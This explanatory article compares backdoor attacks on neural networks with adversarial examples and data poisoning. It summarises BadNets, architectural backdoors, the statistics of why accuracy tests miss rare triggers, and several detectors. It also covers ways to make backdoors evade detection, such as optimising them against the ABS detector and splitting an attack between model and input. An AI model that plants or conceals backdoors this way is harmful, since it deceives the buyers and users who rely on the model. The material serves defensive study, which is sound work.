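# Backdoor attacks and conventional attacks on machine learning: why backdoors are hard and expensive to detect

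## How a backdoor differs from other attacks on a model

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained or written into it. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a secret signal, called the trigger, the model does what the attacker chose in advance. A trigger can be a few pixels in the corner of a photograph, a phrase in a sentence, or a pair of black-framed glasses on someone facing a camera. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

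Research on backdoors in neural networks, the kind of model behind current image and language systems, took off in 2017, and the first defences followed a year later. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan et al., 2020) concluded that no single defence could prevent every type of backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", reviewed 183 papers on defences and reported more than 3,000 new experiments. It found that how well a defence works still varies substantially with the test set-up.

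A backdoor relies on a secret that someone has placed inside the model, so a defender who wants to find it has to look for something that only the attacker knows. Conventional attacks don't rely on such a secret. In one kind, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its input until the model gets it wrong. In another, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model performs badly.

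### Training and testing a classifier

A neural network that classifies traffic signs, for example, takes a photograph and outputs one class from a fixed list, such as stop, give way or speed limit 80. The network consists of an architecture and parameters. The architecture specifies which operations the network performs, in what order, and which results feed into which. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that these operations use, often millions of them. A developer trains the network by running it on labelled photographs while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. Nobody writes down the network's rule for recognising a stop sign or can simply read it off the weights afterwards.

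To check whether training worked, the developer keeps back some labelled photographs, the test set, and counts how many the finished model gets right. Suppose it gets 9,600 out of 10,000, or 96%. A careful buyer repeats the check with other photographs. The result is a good estimate of how the model will do on photographs like those in the test set, but not on kinds of photographs that the test set lacks.

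### Three attacks on the same classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters after the model has been trained, so that the untampered model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can compute which changes to a stop sign would push the model's output towards another class, then make them in the digital image or, with black and white stickers, on the sign itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the changes directly, while one who lacks them can find the changes by querying the model, typically fewer than 1,000 times with recent techniques. Either way, the changes normally work on only one input, so a different sign needs a new search. The attack doesn't change the classifier, so it would still score 96% on the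 buyer's test.

Universal perturbations are an intermediate case between backdoors and other attacks. Each is a single pattern that makes a model fail on most images. Gao and colleagues describe such a pattern as a "ghost" backdoor, since it acts much like a trigger although nobody planted it. They note that an attacker can use any convenient pattern as a backdoor trigger but cannot choose what a universal perturbation looks like, because the model determines which patterns work. They also note that a planted trigger usually succeeds far more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Because the two attacks look alike, a defender who finds a patch that fools a model has not yet shown that anyone tampered with the model.

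Data poisoning attacks a model earlier, through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples, and the unsuspecting developer trains on them. Conventional poisoning is meant to make the model perform worse. For example, an attacker might swap the "stop" and "give way" labels on a large batch of road sign photographs, reducing a classifier's accuracy from 96% to, say, 80%. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, another group poisoned a spam filter with junk messages full of words from legitimate mail, which made the filter reject good messages. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that standard performance metrics usually expose it, since the damage is large and affects all inputs. The developer may discover the damage only after paying for the training.

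A backdoor attacker also acts before the buyer receives the model, often through the training data too, but wants a classifier that recognises every sign correctly unless it has a yellow sticky note on it, when it outputs "speed limit 80". Gu and colleagues demonstrated such backdoors in 2017, using traffic signs among other things. The buyer's test photographs show signs without sticky notes, so the classifier gets its 9,600 right and passes. Months later, anyone who knows about the note can put one on a stop sign without a computer, access to the model or any knowledge of how it works.

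According to NIST, backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training data and test data. The attacker has to plant the rule during training and later give the model an input containing the trigger. This makes a backdoor harder to mount than an adversarial example, which requires only access to the finished model. In return, the attacker finishes nearly all of the work before the first victim input exists.

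Targeted poisoning, like a backdoor, leaves the model's overall accuracy high, but it uses no trigger. The attacker alters the training data so that the model errs on a few particular inputs chosen at training time, and the attack affects only those inputs. A backdoor trigger also works on new inputs, such as signs first photographed after the model was trained.

| | Adversarial example | Poisoning that lowers accuracy | Backdoor |
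|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | The input, plus the weights or the ability to query the model | Part of the training data or its labels | The training data, the training process, the weights or the architecture; later, the input |
| Moment of attack | After training, while the model is in use | Before or during training | Planting usually before delivery; activation while the model is in use |
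| Work per victim input | A new search for each input, except with universal patterns | None; errors fall on all inputs | Adding the trigger |
| What an accuracy test shows | Normal accuracy, from an intact model | A visible drop | Normal accuracy, from an altered model |
| What the defender must find | Altered inputs as they arrive | The corrupted examples, after the drop in accuracy has given the alarm | An unknown trigger, or traces of it in the data, weights or architecture, with no alarm to start the search |

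As the accuracy row shows, accuracy tests miss a vulnerability to adversarial examples just as they miss a backdoor. But a defender can measure a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples by running the published attacks against it, since these require no secret. A defender can't test for a backdoor this way, because running the attack requires the secret trigger. Fixing a vulnerability to adversarial examples is harder than measuring it. Training on adversarial examples is one of the few remedies that have held up, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Detecting individual altered inputs has turned out to be about as hard as building a model that resists them.

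### The two aims of a backdoor attacker

The definition is short enough to write out. Let f be a clean model, the one that honest training would have produced, and let g be the backdoored model. Let T be the trigger function, which takes an input x and returns the same input with the trigger added: T(x) is the photograph x with a sticky note on the sign. Let y be the target, the output that the attacker wants. The attacker then aims for

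g(x) = f(x) for almost all ordinary inputs x, and

g(T(x)) = y.

The first line keeps the backdoor hidden and is measured by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that a model gets right. The second makes the backdoor useful and is measured by attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model outputs y. Attack success rate can overstate the backdoor's effect if the test includes photographs that already belong to class y. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10%, so only the excess over that is due to the attack.

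The first aim limits what an accuracy test can detect. If f and g disagree on a share d of ordinary inputs, their clean accuracies differ by at most d, because only those inputs can count as right for one model and wrong for the other. If the attacker drives d towards zero, the difference in accuracy also approaches zero, whatever the model does when the trigger is present. The converse does not hold, because two models can have the same accuracy and behave quite differently on inputs outside the test.

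The trigger is unlikely to turn up in the test set by chance. If one ordinary photograph in a million shows such a note on a sign, a test set of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of containing one. Even if it did, the score would fall only from 9,600 to 9,599, or 0.01 percentage points. Chance variation in which photographs end up in the test set is about twenty times as large (the standard error at 96% on 10,000 images is 0.2 points). A larger test set helps very little, because the attacker chose a trigger that rarely appears in ordinary photographs.

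*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements that support this. The team trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy was 81.4% for a model without a backdoor and 81.2% for one backdoored through poisoned data. When the team added the trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner of the image, accuracy fell to 77.8% for the first model and 10.1% for the second, about what random guessing would achieve. (The attack aimed at any wrong answer and not a fixed target, so the paper reports accuracy on triggered inputs instead of an attack success rate.) These results somewhat overstate how well the attack typically works, because the team trained each attack 50 times and kept the best result. But an attacker could do the same and give the buyer only the best model.

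The buyer is also worse off than the definition suggests. The definition compares g with f, but in practice f may not exist. A buyer who receives a model with 81.2% accuracy has no 81.4% model to compare it with, and a gap of 0.2 points would probably not raise suspicion anyway.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, fit backdoors and adversarial examples into one formula, which makes the difference between them exact. Write c for the true class of x, D for a measure of how much two inputs differ, and L for a loss, a number that grows as a model's output departs from a given class. The backdoor attacker wants to make the sum

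D(x, T(x)) + L(g(x), c) + L(g(T(x)), y)

as small as possible, and can vary both the model g and the altered input. The first term asks for an inconspicuous trigger, the second for correct answers on ordinary inputs, the third for the attacker's answer on triggered ones. For an adversarial example the same sum applies with f in place of g. Since f is finished, the middle term is then a constant, and the attacker can vary only the altered input. All the effort goes into finding a change to which f happens to be vulnerable. The backdoor attacker decides on the change first and shapes the model to respond to it.

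In the simplest case, a backdoor trigger works on inputs of every class, and according to Gao and colleagues, most attacks and defences assume this. A class-specific trigger works only on some classes, so the sticky note changes the output for stop signs but not for speed limit signs. One model can also carry several triggers, with one target or several. A trigger can move around the image or change its form, although many detectors assume a fixed pattern. It can also be visible. Faint patterns suit digital attacks but rarely survive changes of light, distance and angle, so an ordinary-looking object is often a better trigger in a street.

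### Where a backdoor can enter

Training data is the easiest entry point for an attacker. Developers collect images and text from websites, volunteers and outside suppliers, and whoever controls one of these sources can contribute poisoned examples without seeing the model. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and gives them a wrong label, which a person looking through the data might notice. Clean-label attacks use only examples whose labels look correct, so they pass a visual inspection, but they usually need more poisoned examples.

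An attacker who controls the training process has more freedom. Gao and colleagues count outsourcing among the easiest routes. A customer sends data and a specification to a company that trains models for others, and the company, or someone inside it, returns a backdoored model. Such an attacker can reach a success rate close to 100%, and can also train the model to evade a known detector while it learns its ordinary task. An attacker who tampers with a widely used software library has less control and cannot see the data or the model, but may reach the largest number of victims. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without showing each other their data, a few compromised participants can be enough to plant a backdoor, although NIST notes that most such backdoors fade if those participants stop taking part. An attacker can even plant a backdoor without altering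 the data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attacker did so by choosing the order in which the model was trained on clean examples.

A third way to insert a backdoor is to change the weights of a finished model. Wu and colleagues classify such changes separately, as weight attacks. Many developers take a model that someone else has published and fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further on their own data. An attacker can download a popular model, add a backdoor and republish it. How long the backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on its type. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested a scenario in which an attacker publishes a classifier for German traffic signs and a user fine-tunes it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data wore off slowly during fine-tuning, while one made by editing the weights directly was gone after a single pass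 through the Belgian data. Even after delivery, an attacker who shares a server with the model can exploit faults in the memory hardware to flip individual bits of the weights while the model is running, so a model that was clean when the defender inspected it may not stay clean.

The architecture is the least obvious place for a backdoor. The attacker adds a branch to the model's computation that contributes little or nothing until the trigger appears. Training sets the weights around this branch but does not remove it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the architectural backdoor reduced clean accuracy more than the poisoned data had (to 80.2%, against 81.4% for the model without a backdoor) and brought accuracy on triggered inputs down to 10.0%. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then simulated a defender who discards all the weights and retrains the same architecture from scratch on a different task,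 using photographs of faces. This removed the backdoors from poisoned data and edited weights, but the architectural one survived, and the trigger still reduced the model to guessing.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a similar experiment by Langford and colleagues on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. After complete retraining, the attack success rate was still 96.2% for an architectural backdoor but fell below 2% for a backdoor in the weights. According to the survey, the compiler, the program that translates a model for a particular chip, can also insert the branch afterwards, so the tampering need not be in the code that a developer reads.

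An architectural backdoor's weakness is that it leaves a visible structure. Bober-Irizar and colleagues argue that it needs a direct connection from the input to a late stage of the network, which a reviewer could look for. But in a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part, according to Childress and colleagues. Automatic scanning may instead raise false alarms. A scanner from the security company Protect AI has flagged publicly available models as containing architectural backdoors, but no public analysis has shown that any of the suspicious branches can be triggered, so it is hard to say how common these backdoors are outside laboratories.

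### What the defender can see

A defender's chances of finding a backdoor depend on what they have access to. A developer who has the training data, the weights and control over training is in the best position. They can look for poisoned examples, for instance by running the data through the network and checking whether some examples of a class produce internal activity unlike the rest. According to NIST, this works better when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned than against a stealthy attack. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work NIST summarises, showed that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, a yellow square that always goes with "speed limit 80" is a regularity in the data, just like the red rim of the sign. Searching the training data also won't reveal a backdoor that came in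 through the architecture or a compiler, because it isn't in the data.

Most buyers of a model have only its weights. They can run the model on any input, compute how its output would change with each pixel, and examine the parameters. They do not know what the trigger looks like, which class it leads to, or whether there is one at all. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible even for small ones. A three-by-three-pixel patch in full colour has 27 values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10^65 patterns, without counting the possible positions in the image. Defenders must therefore use the weights to guide a search, or learn from other models what a backdoored one tends to look like. The second approach can require training thousands of models to judge one.

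A defender who can only query the model, such as a customer of an online service, sees its inputs and outputs but cannot examine its weights or directly compute which changes to an input would matter. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, a compiler-level backdoor that responds only to extremely specific input patterns and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. They write that testing from outside cannot detect it. The defender can then only monitor incoming inputs and flag suspicious ones, and each check must be fast enough to keep up with the running system.

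Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed start from a model that someone else has already trained, and a third intervene during training. Whichever stage a defence targets, researchers usually assume that the defender has clean, trusted examples for measuring accuracy and judging what counts as normal behaviour. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, collections of small images that take little computation to process, and only about a fifth on ImageNet. The papers almost never report running time, memory or computing cost, so a buyer can seldom tell from them whether checking a large model is affordable.

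## The BadNets stop sign: a backdoored model that passes its accuracy test

In 2017, training a large neural network could take weeks on many processors, so many users paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied what a dishonest supplier could do, and called a backdoored network a BadNet.

Gu and colleagues' main scenario is outsourced training. The buyer measures the returned network's accuracy on test images the supplier has never seen and accepts the network only if it reaches a minimum. That minimum may come from a contract, from experience or from a simpler network the buyer has trained in-house. The supplier can do anything during training but can't change the architecture, because the buyer specified it and would notice. If the supplier could change it, the attack would be easy, since they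 could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether the buyer's own architecture, given the right weights, could both classify images and respond to the trigger.

### Digits with one bright pixel

BadNets first tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns across the image, and two fully connected layers, which turn those patterns into a class. When trained on clean data, it classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. To plant the backdoor, the attacker copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, mislabelled them and put them in the training set.

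BadNets trained 90 networks with the single-pixel trigger, one for every pair of a true digit and a wrong answer. The least successful, which learned to read a 1 with the bright pixel as a 5, still gave the attacker's answer 99.91% of the time. In a harder version, a single network had to raise every triggered digit by one, so that it read a 3 as a 4. It did so for more than 99% of the triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the honestly trained network.

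Poisoned copies equal to 10% of the training set were enough to implant the backdoor. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean images, so an attacker who wants the model to pass the accuracy test has a reason to keep the share small.

### The note on the stop sign

The second task was closer to a real use. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a standard network that locates a sign in a photograph and then classifies it as a stop, speed limit or warning sign. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. They wanted the networks to read a stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign.

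| Share of photographs, in % | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs classified correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limit signs classified correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs classified correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs classified correctly | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limit | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

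They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The yellow squares in the training images had been pasted in digitally, without any correction for the angle of the sign, but the backdoor still worked on a real object. This test used only one sign, and the success rates in the table come from edited images, so neither measures how often the note would work from a moving car.

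Another version of the attack aimed to make the network give any wrong answer. The backdoored network's accuracy dropped to 1.3% on signs with a yellow square. The accuracy of the network without a backdoor also fell on these photographs, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the square itself makes signs a little harder to classify.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a downloaded network for a new task removes a backdoor. They adapted their backdoored US sign network to Swedish signs by keeping the convolutional layers and training new fully connected layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs. People often reused networks this way because convolutional layers detect edges, colours and shapes that are useful for most images.

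The Swedish network built on the BadNet classified 74.9% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 72.7% for the one built on the US network without a backdoor. A user choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. Adding the trigger to the signs lowered its accuracy by 13.3 points, to 61.6%, but lowered the other network's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

So the backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. The experiment measured only the loss of accuracy, not whether the attacker could still choose which wrong answer the network gave. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by 20, the Swedish network got 45.1% of triggered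 photographs right and 68.3% of clean ones. Multiplying by 100 lowered these figures to 30.8% and 59.4%, and a user might well reject a network with such poor clean accuracy.

The backdoor probably survived because the user keeps the layer that contains these neurons. Training changes a connection in proportion to the activity that passes through it. These neurons barely fire on clean Swedish photographs, so their connections to the new layers stay close to their random starting values. When the trigger appears, the neurons fire and disturb the classification through these largely untrained connections.

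Whether a backdoor survives retraining therefore depends partly on how much of the network the user retrains. The Belgian experiment by Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that a backdoor from poisoned data can wear off slowly. But attackers can plan for retraining. NIST describes "latent" backdoors, designed to survive fine-tuning of the last few layers. *Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented one that becomes active only after the user has fine-tuned the model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning weakened its backdoor much more in some image classifiers than in others, and describes fine-tuning as unreliable as the only defence. Some language models also keep their backdoors through further training.

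More aggressive repairs damage clean models, so a buyer can't simply repair every model as a precaution. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) compared several repair methods and found that the two existing ones that erased backdoors thoroughly also lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average. The two that left clean models intact removed only part of the backdoor.

Swapping a downloaded model for a backdoored one would not have been difficult at the time. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, lets users check that a download matches what the publisher released. But in the 2019 version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues found that 20 of 27 model pages linked from the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular repository, gave no checksum. For one well-known model, the checksum did not match the file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. A bug in Keras, a widely used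 software library, stopped it from verifying checksums at all. Fixing these problems protects users if someone swaps the model between the publisher and the user, but not if the publisher is the attacker.

### Why the accuracy test misses the trigger

An accuracy score is an average, so each kind of photograph affects it in proportion to how common it is. Stop signs with a yellow note on them are so rare that they barely affect the score.

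Suppose that the trigger occurs naturally in a share p of all photographs. A randomly chosen photograph lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen ones all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the test set contains the trigger at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is one in a million and n is 10,000, the chance is the 1% from the earlier example. To raise it to 95%, the buyer needs (1 − p)^n to be 0.05, which takes about 3 million labelled photographs. For the digits, Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is dark in all the ordinary images, so p is zero and no number of images would be enough.

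A larger test set also makes it harder to notice a single photograph that triggers the backdoor, because one more mistake among n photographs lowers the measured accuracy by only 1/n. A classifier with 96% accuracy makes about 120,000 mistakes on 3 million photographs. If one of those mistakes was on a stop sign with a note on it, the buyer would have no reason to look at it more closely than at the others.

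Planting the backdoor may also reduce accuracy on clean images, which could in principle reveal it. But two honestly trained networks rarely have equal accuracy either, because they start from different random weights and see the images in a different order. Gu and colleagues reported only one honestly trained network for each task, so their results don't measure this variation directly, but they do show how small the reduction can be. In the 2019 version, the 90 backdoored digit networks had clean errors between 0.45% and 0.67%, against 0.5% for the honestly trained one. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, that is 45 to 67 mistakes instead of about 50. The standard error of such a count is about 7, so the worst of the 90 stands out slightly, most don't stand out at all, and an attacker would deliver one of the better ones.

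The traffic-sign results are less clear. Gu and colleagues describe the accuracy of all their BadNets as comparable to the honest network's or only marginally lower. This is fair for the yellow square and the flower in the table, but the bomb network lost 2.9 points, and the network that aimed at any wrong answer lost 3.6. A buyer who insisted on 90% would have rejected both, along with the yellow-square network at 89.3%, but would have accepted the flower network at 90.2%. That buyer would also have rejected an honest network that reached only 89%.

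### Stricter accuracy tests

A much larger test set would measure ordinary accuracy precisely enough to expose poisoning that lowers it by, say, half a percentage point, but it would help very little against a rare trigger. If a fraction p of photographs contain the trigger and the network gets all of them wrong, its accuracy falls by about p, however many photographs the buyer tests. The standard error of the measured accuracy is the square root of a(1 − a)/n, where a is the accuracy and n is the number of photographs tested, so shrinking it to p takes a(1 − a)/p² photographs. With 96% accuracy and a trigger that occurs once in a million photographs, the buyer would need about 38 billion labelled photographs, and would also need to know exactly how accurate the network would have been without the backdoor.

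The trigger need not be that rare. If it occurred once in a thousand photographs, a test set of 10,000 would contain it about ten times on average, and the expected loss of accuracy would be 0.1 points, half the standard error. Everyday objects are riskier triggers for an attacker. NIST mentions sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition systems. If 5% of the people in the test photographs wore sunglasses and any pair worked as the trigger, accuracy would drop by almost five points, and the buyer would soon see what the failures had in common.

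Measuring accuracy separately for each class is more useful than measuring overall accuracy, because it catches poisoning that mostly affects one class and barely changes the average. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time. They note that a validation set would probably reveal this attack. In their own traffic sign results, accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88.3% in the honest network to 76.3% in the network backdoored with the bomb trigger. It fell to 84.7% in the network backdoored with the flower, even though that network's overall accuracy was slightly higher than the honest network's. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about models that a defender has tried to repair, which can have good overall clean accuracy even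 though they have become worse at particular classes.

A buyer who saw 76.3% accuracy on speed limit signs would have good reason to ask questions, but a shortage of good training photographs could produce the same figure. The figure also would not point to stop signs, the class under attack. Accuracy on clean stop signs was between 87.8% and 89.9% in the three BadNets, close to the honest network's 89.7%. A backdoor also doesn't have to cause such a loss. In the digit network that raised every triggered digit by one, the error in each class stayed within about 0.2 points of the honest network's. An attacker can measure accuracy per class as easily as the buyer can and keep training until no class looks unusual.

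Keeping the test set private stops a supplier from inflating the score by training on the test photographs, but it doesn't stop the BadNets attack. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker never sees the buyer's test images, and the attack only needs those images to be ordinary. A private set would help if the buyer filled it with odd photographs, such as signs with stickers, notes and graffiti. Someone who happened to try yellow notes would have found the BadNet's backdoor, even without an exact match, since a real note worked on a network trained with digital squares. However, the buyer would have to guess the trigger, and Gu and colleagues report that the attack worked with every sticker pattern they tried.

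The buyer could also compare the network with a second one from another source. If the first is clearly less accurate, something went wrong in training. This test would catch ordinary poisoning as long as the second network had not learned from the same data. Comparing the two networks' answers photograph by photograph gives more detail but also turns up many differences unrelated to an attack. Two untampered classifiers with 96% accuracy can disagree on up to 8% of photographs, or 800 out of 10,000. If none of the photographs contains the trigger, none of the disagreements comes from the backdoor. A buyer who can afford to train an equally good network for comparison has little need for the supplier's, and using a weaker one makes an attack harder to detect.

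A second network is more useful after the purchase. If both networks classify every sign the car passes, they will probably disagree about a stop sign with a note on it, unless they share the backdoor. But running both doubles the computation and produces false alarms whenever they disagree for other reasons. This check also finds the backdoor only once someone uses it.

A defender can detect a backdoor before the model goes into use by comparing weights instead of accuracy. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measured how far the weights of suspect small language models departed from those of clean fine-tuned models. The method flagged every backdoor in the paper. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had learned at a slower rate than the others, but correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed these false alarms. The defender still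 needs suitable clean models for comparison, and for one of the three model families the alarm threshold was based on only one clean model.

### Clean accuracy in recent attacks

Accuracy tests reveal no more about backdoors than they did in 2017. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) lists minimal impact on clean performance as one of the two requirements for a successful backdoor. It measures that impact by comparing the backdoored model with a clean counterpart tested under identical conditions, but a buyer usually has no clean counterpart to test.

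The same pattern appears outside image recognition. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tested a model that detects faults in computer-controlled equipment. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's alarms that are correct with the share of real faults the model finds. The experiment poisoned between 10% and 40% of the data, and the backdoored model scored high on clean data and low on data with the trigger.

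Some new attacks do reduce accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues start from a trained image classifier, change a small part of its weights and add random noise to hide the changes from anyone who inspects them. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Someone who had the original would notice a loss of 8.5 points at once, but a buyer who has only the altered version would have little reason to suspect a backdoor, because many classifiers without one are also mediocre.

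In 2017, Gu and colleagues suggested that defenders might examine the parts of a network that never become active during validation. Their own traffic sign networks would have been good candidates for this check because they had three groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. But according to Choudhary and colleagues, each new defence has exploited traces that existing attacks left, and attackers have designed later attacks to suppress those traces.

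## Adversarial examples and backdoors tested on the same models

A buyer who can't find a backdoor by measuring accuracy might try the tools researchers built against adversarial examples. Some of these measure how easily small changes to an image fool a model, and others flag suspicious inputs as they arrive. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups studied both attacks on the same image classifiers to see what the attacks have in common and whether a defence against one helps against the other. Their detection rates are out of date because both attacks and detectors have changed, but more recent comparisons still show the same basic difference.

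Adversarial examples and backdoors both change which side of a classifier's decision boundary an image falls on. Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary separates them. An attacker creates an adversarial example by altering an image so that it crosses the boundary, whereas targeted poisoning alters the training data so that the boundary moves past the image. A backdoor attack does some of both, reshaping the boundary during training so that one fixed change, the trigger, later moves almost any image across it.

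### One framework for both attacks

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, expressed all three attacks as one optimisation problem. The attacker wants the model to assign an image to class t, and can change the image x, the weights θ or both. The attacker then looks for the x and θ that minimise

L(x, t; θ) + λF(x) + νS(θ).

L is small when the model confidently outputs t. F, the fidelity loss, is the largest change to any pixel value. S, the specificity loss, is the share of other images on which the altered model disagrees with the original. The numbers λ and ν are the weights the attacker gives to these two losses. As in Wu and colleagues' formula, keeping the model fixed gives an adversarial example, keeping the image fixed gives targeted poisoning, and making the same change to every image, aimed at a single class, gives a backdoor.

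Pang and colleagues solved the problem by alternately adjusting the image with the model fixed and retraining the model with the image fixed. This usually took fewer than 20 rounds. They used four collections of images: CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, skin lesions with seven diagnoses, and traffic signs in 43 classes. The unmodified models' accuracy ranged from 88.2% on the skin lesions to 99.1% on the traffic signs. In each collection, they attacked 1,000 test images, choosing a wrong class at random as the target for each.

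A small change of one kind saved a large change of the other. On traffic signs, altering the image by 5% of what an adversarial example alone would need reduced the disturbance to other images by more than 48%, compared with poisoning alone. On CIFAR-10, accepting a tenth of the disturbance that poisoning alone would cause reduced the necessary change to the image by 37%. (The paper's text names the wrong loss at this point, but the context shows what it means.)

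These percentages are relative, and the absolute reduction in accuracy loss can be tiny. Poisoning alone lowered accuracy on traffic signs by only 0.27 points, so halving that loss would barely change the result of a buyer's test. On the ImageNet subset, it lowered accuracy by 3.83 points, which a buyer might notice.

Pang and colleagues use geometry to explain why a small change to the image disproportionately reduces the effect on other images. An attacker who changes only the model has to push the decision boundary out into a bulge that reaches the image, and every other image inside the bulge changes class too. Pang and colleagues treat the bulge as the cap of a sphere in d dimensions, with a height h equal to the image's distance from the boundary. The volume of a shallow cap grows roughly as h^((d+1)/2). If the attacker first moves the image 5% of the way to the boundary, h shrinks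 by 5%, but in 50 dimensions the volume shrinks by about 73%. They prove that in this simplified setting, the volume always shrinks by a larger proportion than the height. Real decision boundaries aren't spherical, so the proof explains the direction of the measured effect better than its size.

The two changes also strengthen each other. On images of skin lesions, an attacker limited to 20% of the usual change to the image got the model to assign about 25% probability to the wrong diagnosis. Poisoning with 20% of the usual disturbance produced a probability of about 40%. Combining the two under the same limits produced a probability above 80%.

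Splitting an attack between the model and the image helps an attacker avoid detectors that check only one of them. On the ImageNet subset, Pang and colleagues shifted part of the attack from the model to the image, up to 35% of the change that an adversarial example would need. A check for altered models then detected 44% of attacks, down from 63%, while the detection rates of two checks for altered inputs rose from about 17% to around 50%. An attacker can choose a point in between where none of the three works well. The check for altered models also needed the attacker's image, because it measured how sharply the model's loss curves around that image. A buyer inspecting a model before use wouldn't have the image.

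Adversarial training, the standard defense against adversarial examples, didn't stop the combined attack either. After Pang and colleagues adversarially retrained the skin lesion models, an ordinary adversarial attack succeeded less than 40% of the time, even when it could change pixel values by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined attack succeeded almost 80% of the time with changes of at most 0.001.

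Pang and colleagues then applied the method to an actual backdoor attack, TrojanNN, which designs a trigger and then retrains the model to respond to it. Adjusting the trigger and the model alternately produced triggers that were smaller or more transparent but worked equally well. The detector ABS had found nearly all the original TrojanNN backdoors on CIFAR-10. When Pang and colleagues optimised the attack against ABS and used a large trigger, the detection rate fell to 40%.

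### Detecting triggered inputs

In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether four detectors designed for adversarial examples could also detect inputs containing backdoor triggers.

The first detector, model mutation, adds random noise to the model's weights and counts how many of 100 altered copies classify an input differently. Adversarial examples usually lie just across the decision boundary, so a little noise changes their class. Triggered inputs lie much further from it, because the same trigger has to work on many different images. Jin and colleagues therefore reversed the test. They added enough noise to change the class of most clean images and flagged inputs whose class stayed the same.

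The second detector tracks how an input's predicted class changes across the network's layers. At each layer, a simple classifier predicts the class by comparing the network's activity on the input with its activity on clean examples. For a clean image, the predictions tend to settle on one class early. For an adversarial or triggered input, they start near the true class and switch to the wrong one in later layers.

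The other two detectors compare an input with clean examples of the class the model assigned it to. Kernel density estimation measures how close the input is to these examples in the last hidden layer, giving the most weight to nearby ones. A stop sign that a backdoored model classifies as a speed limit sign will often lie far from real speed limit signs. Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances to the nearest examples in several layers. It is high when these distances are nearly equal, which suggests that the input lies outside the group of clean examples.

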